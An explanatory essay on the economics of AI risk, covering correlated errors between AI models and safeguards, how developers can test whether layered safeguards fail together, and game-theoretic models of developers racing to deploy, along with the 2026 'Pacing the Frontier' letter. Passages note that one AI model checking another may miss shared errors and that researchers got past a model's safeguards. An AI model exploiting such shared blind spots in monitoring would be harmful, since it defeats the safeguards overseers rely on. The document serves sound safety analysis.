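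*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures how similar AI models' forecasting errors are. It compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models may have seen some of the answers during training, but leaving out those questions hardly changed the result.

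At the average error correlation of 0.77, combining forecasts from three equally good AI models reduces the typical error by only about 8% compared with using one. The reduction would be about 32% at a correlation of 0.2 and 42% if the errors were independent.

Improving models may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones seem to become more alike. If a developer uses one AI model to check another, the checker may therefore overlook the errors it would have made itself.

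Wrong forecasts and exam answers are very different from accidents that could ruin a company, and both studies used models that are now old. Their results make it less safe to assume that developers' failures are independent, but do not show how often two developers would suffer a serious loss in the same month.

If that did happen, a rescue would be harder to arrange. A rival bought Knight Capital a year after its trading error, and General Motors kept Cruise going for a year after its accident. An AI developer in trouble might not find such a buyer or backer if the same fault had hurt the whole industry. But its customers would also have fewer alternatives, so it might keep more of its market than if it had failed alone.

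### When it helps for failures to coincide

Failures that happen together make harm more likely in a system with backups, where harm occurs only if everything fails. They can make harm less frequent in a system where any one failure is enough to cause it, because the failures are concentrated on fewer occasions.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies an AI system that guards a computer network in two steps. It first decides whether traffic is an attack, then identifies the kind of attack, and the job fails if either step does. In Li's example, each step fails 5% of the time and the failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average Li measured.

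| | If independent | With Li's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The correlation makes the two-step job about 15% less likely to fail. If the second step were a backup for the first, the same correlation would make a complete failure nearly seven times as likely.

A company faces some losses that it could survive one at a time but not all at once, and others that would each close it. It is safer when the first kind come separately and the second kind come together. For example, if four independent dangers each have a 2% chance per year of closing the company, its yearly chance of closure is 7.8%. If the four always coincide, the chance is only 2%.

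The public's risk from several developers can work the same way. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of five developers releases a dangerous system is 23% if their misjudgements are independent. If they all made the same misjudgements, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. But if they were wrong, none of them would notice the mistake and warn the others.

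### How to measure whether failures come together

A developer can find out with fairly few tests whether its safeguards share a large weakness. It should send the same dangerous requests to all of them, let each one finish even if another has already caught the request, and record which ones fail. In the earlier example, a shared cause lets 0.5% of requests past all five safeguards. By Li's formula, about 600 tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one such request. If the safeguards were independent, that chance would be only 0.6%, so even one request that got past all five would be strong evidence against independence.

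Proving that safeguards are independent is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 100,000 gets past all five, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests with none getting through. The tests would also have to resemble real attacks. A persistent attacker will look for the one request that gets through, much as Amazon's researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

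Testing safeguards in pairs isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Li describes two cases that no amount of data on pairs could distinguish. In both, three steps each fail half the time and any two fail together 27% of the time, but all three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other.

Developers should also check where a correlation comes from. Li first measured an average correlation of 0.78, then found that the two steps had the same correct answers under different names. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. Using a different AI model for the second step made little difference, because some network traffic was hard for every model to classify. A developer that buys its backup from a competitor may therefore gain less independence than it expects. A safeguard that uses different information, such as a customer's payment history,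 might add more.

Data on customers' losses are scarcer. Leung and colleagues have linked their list of risks to 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents, but these reports don't show how often customers would make claims or how much those claims would cost. To work out what share of losses came from shared faults that hit many customers at once, insurers and developers would have to record which model and version each customer was using, when the loss began, what caused it and how much it cost.

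After a developer has an accident, it is useful to compare its borrowing costs with those of other AI companies. If only its own costs rise, it might still find a financially healthy partner to rescue it, but if everyone's costs rise, it would need to have the cash already. Developers could also test whether an attack that works on one model works on the others, and share the results. If they found a fault in several models before anyone exploited it, the developers of those models would all have time to repair it.

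## How rivals' choices move the limits

The cap on safety spending depends partly on what other developers do. In the ruin example, losing 50 cents of sales for every dollar of safety spending raised the lowest possible ruin probability from 2.7% to 10.9%. If every developer took the same precautions and customers kept buying, the developer would keep those sales and the probability would fall back to 2.7%.

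In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this model is static, so developers cannot watch each other and respond. Newer models let developers wait and change course, but give different results on whether developers would do so.

### Deploying at an expected loss

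In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers two developers that are close to finishing an AI system able to do any intellectual work a person can. V is what the system would be worth if it were safe, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, a disaster costs each developer D, even one that did not deploy. S is the share of V that goes to the developer that comes second.

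The developer that deploys first can expect to gain

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

A developer that thinks its rival is about to deploy will compare L with F. The cost of the disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying is profitable on average only if L is above zero, so V has to exceed

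(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.9, S is 0.2 and D is 100. The first threshold is then 18.5 and the second is 27.8. If the system is worth 22, the developer that deploys first expects to lose 4.2 and the other expects to lose 6.0. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but a developer that expects its rival to deploy loses less by deploying first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

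A larger disaster widens this range. If D is 500, the second threshold rises to 83.3 but the first stays at 18.5. With a system worth 22, the first developer now expects to lose 44.2 and the second 46.0, so going first is still better by 1.9. The larger disaster makes deployment much worse for both but gives neither a reason to hold back. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence is different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. It expects to suffer a war only if it strikes, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

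A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%, it will deploy first if the system is worth more than 9.1, instead of 18.5. The developers most worried about a disaster can also be the quickest to deploy. If this developer would lose more than 200 in a disaster, it will deploy first even if the system is worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying.

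This assumes that the rival is about to deploy. A developer sure that its rival would wait would compare L with zero and refuse to deploy anything worth less than 27.8. Tan discusses a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins. They find that both sides can hold back if the harm from the disaster would exceed the value of being first.

### Liability and a shared prize

The cost of the disaster cancels out because both developers bear it. A penalty that only the deploying developer pays would not cancel out. Tan suggests making developers deposit money before they deploy and taking it from any that deploy without an independent safety certificate. A penalty that depended on the disaster itself would be useless if nobody were left to collect it. In Tan's formulas, which are slightly different, the developer loses its deposit P if the system is unsafe. The first threshold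 then becomes

(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π).

Someone who counted both developers' losses would deploy only if V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 33.3 in the example. A deposit of 80 raises the first threshold to that level. If the second developer got nothing, the deposit would have to be 200, twice what the disaster costs each developer. Tan admits that no company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still make developers wait longer, and they might be able to afford the full amount for disasters that are serious but limited.

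Even with the deposit of 80, a developer that deploys at 33.3 expects to lose 4, because it still deploys only to avoid coming second. Sharing the prize removes that reason. If the second developer gets a third of V, both of the original thresholds rise to 33.3, so the first developer no longer deploys at a loss. If D is 500, the second developer's share has to be about 45%. With equal shares, nobody gains by going first. Developers could agree in advance to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a promise to share very large profits. But the winner would control the world's most valuable technology, which would put it in a good position to break its promise.

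In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) study a race in which only the winner bears the risk. Players who develop unsafely move 50% faster, but the winner may lose everything it has earned. In a simulated population, most players always choose unsafe development if the maximum risk is 10%. If it is 90%, they usually start safely and then copy their opponent. Private risk therefore makes these simulated players more careful, as Tan's formulas predict. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had earlier run an experiment with real people playing the same game. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference, but players' choices were related to what their opponent had just done.

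### Two developers that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two developers who can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the capability level above which AI becomes dangerous, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while both developers stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk that can grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

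Each developer's profit grows at a rate α as it advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival advances. The safe speed is a fraction g of the racing speed. In the paper's worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. A developer that slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing loses profit growth of (1 − g)α, or 1 per period. If its rival slows too, it loses only (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, because the rival's slower progress reduces its profit less.

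What the developers do depends on how the hazard of racing compares with these two numbers, 0.5 and 1. Because the hazard can rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would reduce profits by the same amount. If this constant hazard is below 0.5, the developers cannot keep to the safe speed, because either would gain by racing. If it is above 1, racing forever is not in their interest, and a developer would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between 0.5 and 1, there are two stable outcomes, one where both developers race and one where both keep to the safe speed.

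In the worked example, the hazard is 0.9, and one developer has a small lead and is exactly at the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the last two values in the table, and the first follows from their formulas. Each value is a multiple of the leader's initial rate of profit.

| What the developers do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows, its rival catches up, then both keep to the safe speed | 0.370 |
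| Both race throughout | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, its rival catches up, then both race | 0.340 |

Slowing down increases the leader's value by about 7% if the rival then slows down too, and reduces it by about 1.5% if the rival doesn't. The leader's finances are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether it can afford to slow down. The developers can sustain the safe speed by threatening to race forever if either speeds up.

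When safety progresses faster, a developer loses less by slowing down. If the hazard were a constant 0.9 above the threshold and g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.4. A developer would then slow down even if its rival never did. In the paper, though, the safety threshold rises by itself and neither developer has to pay for it.

The leader also has to let its rival catch up, which may be hard for a company that has promised its investors a lead. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. So an agreement to slow down is easier to reach early.

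### What hidden progress changes

AI developers use new models internally before they release them, so a developer may not notice for months that a rival has sped up. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the developers can keep to the safe speed only if they discover each other's progress within about 0.61 periods. With a longer delay, a developer could secretly build a lead that raised its profit by more than a third, and the threat of a race would no longer deter it from speeding up.

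Outside evaluators who work inside a company can shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down may therefore gain by revealing progress it would normally treat as a trade secret.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from building more capable models, not from using existing ones. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, competition can raise the hazard they accept only up to a limit. With one set of the paper's numbers, a developer whose rival had never started would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43 per period, while two competitors would stop by the time it reached 0.8. If developers learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

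Faster news about a rival does not always help, because each developer would rather stop second. If each has very little trust that the other will ever stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster news can at first make things worse, because a developer loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Tan expects that near the end of a race, a developer that learns its rival has almost finished may rush out an unsafe system.

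### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the reasons developers race. It reuses the earlier 18-month scenario, in which three companies race and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes to research into stronger models. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

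A company in this model has three reasons to hurry. Money is worth more the sooner it comes. The company counts only the damage a catastrophe would do to itself, not to the other two companies. It is also more likely to win a large commercial prize if it arrives first. Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their combined value.

| | Share of computing for research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
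|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They count all the danger their own research adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Gan also calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving money later. A racing company requires 8.3 points, of which 0.25 again comes from the later income, 0.50 from ignoring the other companies' losses, and 7.5 from the prize.

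The prize's share of the extra danger depends on whether Gan removes the prize before or after making the companies count all the danger they add. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing it second accounts for only 39%. The average across the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% in a version of the scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same reward.

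Gan chose the strength of the prize's reward for speed, rather than measuring it, so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The prize therefore accounts for whatever part of that share the other two reasons can't explain. If speed mattered half as much for winning, the companies would put 8% into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

Racing also undoes part of the benefit of better safety research. If the same amount of research produced 25% more safety knowledge and the companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would find it worthwhile to go faster, which would raise the chance to 66%.

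### What one developer achieves by slowing down

In Gan's model, if one company cuts the share of its computing power used for research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the company would achieve if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

The last column of this table is not in the paper but follows from its formulas.

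| The careful company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Careful company's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

The company loses less than the last column suggests, because a catastrophe would destroy it too. Cutting research lowers its chance of winning the prize, but a better chance of surviving partly offsets that loss. By Gan's measure, the company's expected value falls by about 2% if it cuts research to 10%, by 4% at 5%, and by 21% at 0.06%. Even a company acting alone therefore loses little from a moderate slowdown, though it loses much more from an almost complete stop. The measure leaves out sales to customers, who would get the computing power that research no longer used, and the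 cash the company would need in the meantime.

More competitors make the race faster. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies instead of three, and 81% with four or five. This bears on whether a careful developer should let itself fail, since its exit would slow the race between the others. But Gan assumes that each remaining company keeps only its own computing power. If the survivors bought the failed company's chips and hired its staff, the benefit could disappear.

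In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. This is why a voluntary pledge fails in that model, though it can succeed in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Whether real developers could keep a pledge depends on how quickly they can see and respond to each other's moves.

### What AI companies' employees asked for

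On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not call for a slowdown. They think AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

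The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list later grew to 1,386. Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

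Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In Tan's example, this holds only if the system is worth between 27.8 and 33.3. Between 18.5 and 27.8, a developer would rather wait if it could be sure that its rival would too. Good information about each other might then be enough for both to wait, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a rule that somebody enforces.

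Some AI developers' leaders say they would support a pause if their rivals paused too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would do so if every competitor joined. *Racing to Ruin* quotes his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic later told investors it did not intend to slow down alone.

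In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law that would bind every developer in the United States. Outside assessors would test the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of any that were too dangerous. A careful developer would then lose fewer customers to a careless one. But the law would mainly control releases, so companies could keep racing to build stronger models for their own use.

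On September 29, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before, although the audits might improve each company's safety work.

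### China, verification and self-interest

The first objection is that a slowdown in the United States would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", so supporters also have to overcome the suspicion that its purpose is to hold China back. Some of them have given grounds for that suspicion. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Amodei, in a separate debate about published models, warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States.

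By Gan's figures, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but only to 47% if American companies can delay by just 12 months before a foreign rival catches up. That is still a large reduction. Developers could lower the chance further in the same 12 months by using the time for safety research. They do so in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, where the chance falls to 8%. In the 47% estimate, safety research never gets more than 5% of computing power.

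Verification is a harder problem, because everyone would have to know whether the others were complying. The statement includes an admission that the tools do not exist yet and a request for help developing them. Observers could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would find it harder to tell whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to train a stronger model. In Gan's model, a company that secretly sped up while the others obeyed the rule would improve its odds of winning the prize.

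Critics also suspect the companies of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect today's leading companies. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked for Anthropic. In Gan's model, the common rule more than triples the companies' combined expected value, mostly by making them more likely to survive. A rule can benefit both the companies and the public, but the companies would also profit from one that kept new competitors out and did little for safety. Gan suggests that competition authorities should treat agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. It would also help to see whether the large companies accept rules that burden them more than they burden newcomers.

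### What would show that a developer could slow down alone

The value of second place is the easiest of these quantities to observe. Anthropic's sales kept growing in the summer of 2026 while its models were behind, so in today's market a developer that falls slightly behind can keep most of its business. Stronger evidence would be a developer that stayed six months behind for a year and still kept its customers, staff and investors. Even that would not show how much second place is worth if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

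Customers' behaviour could also provide a rough check on Gan's figure for the strength of the prize, which implies that a three-month lead raises a company's odds of winning against a given rival by about 25%. Businesses that buy from several developers can switch easily, so changes in their spending when one developer overtakes another should show how much a lead is worth. If a three-month lead moved spending by much less than 25% and the change faded when the rival caught up, developers would have more room to slow down than Gan assumes.

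Rivals' reactions are harder to observe. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks and eleven days, too short to see whether other companies slowed down, sped up or ignored them. After a longer pause, the amount of computing power other companies put into training new models in the following months would be useful evidence. Developers don't publish this, but an evaluator with access to several of them could report the total without revealing any one company's plans. If the rivals cut their research, even by less than the fall from 50% to 35% in Gan's model, it would be wrong to assume they would simply take the careful developer's place.
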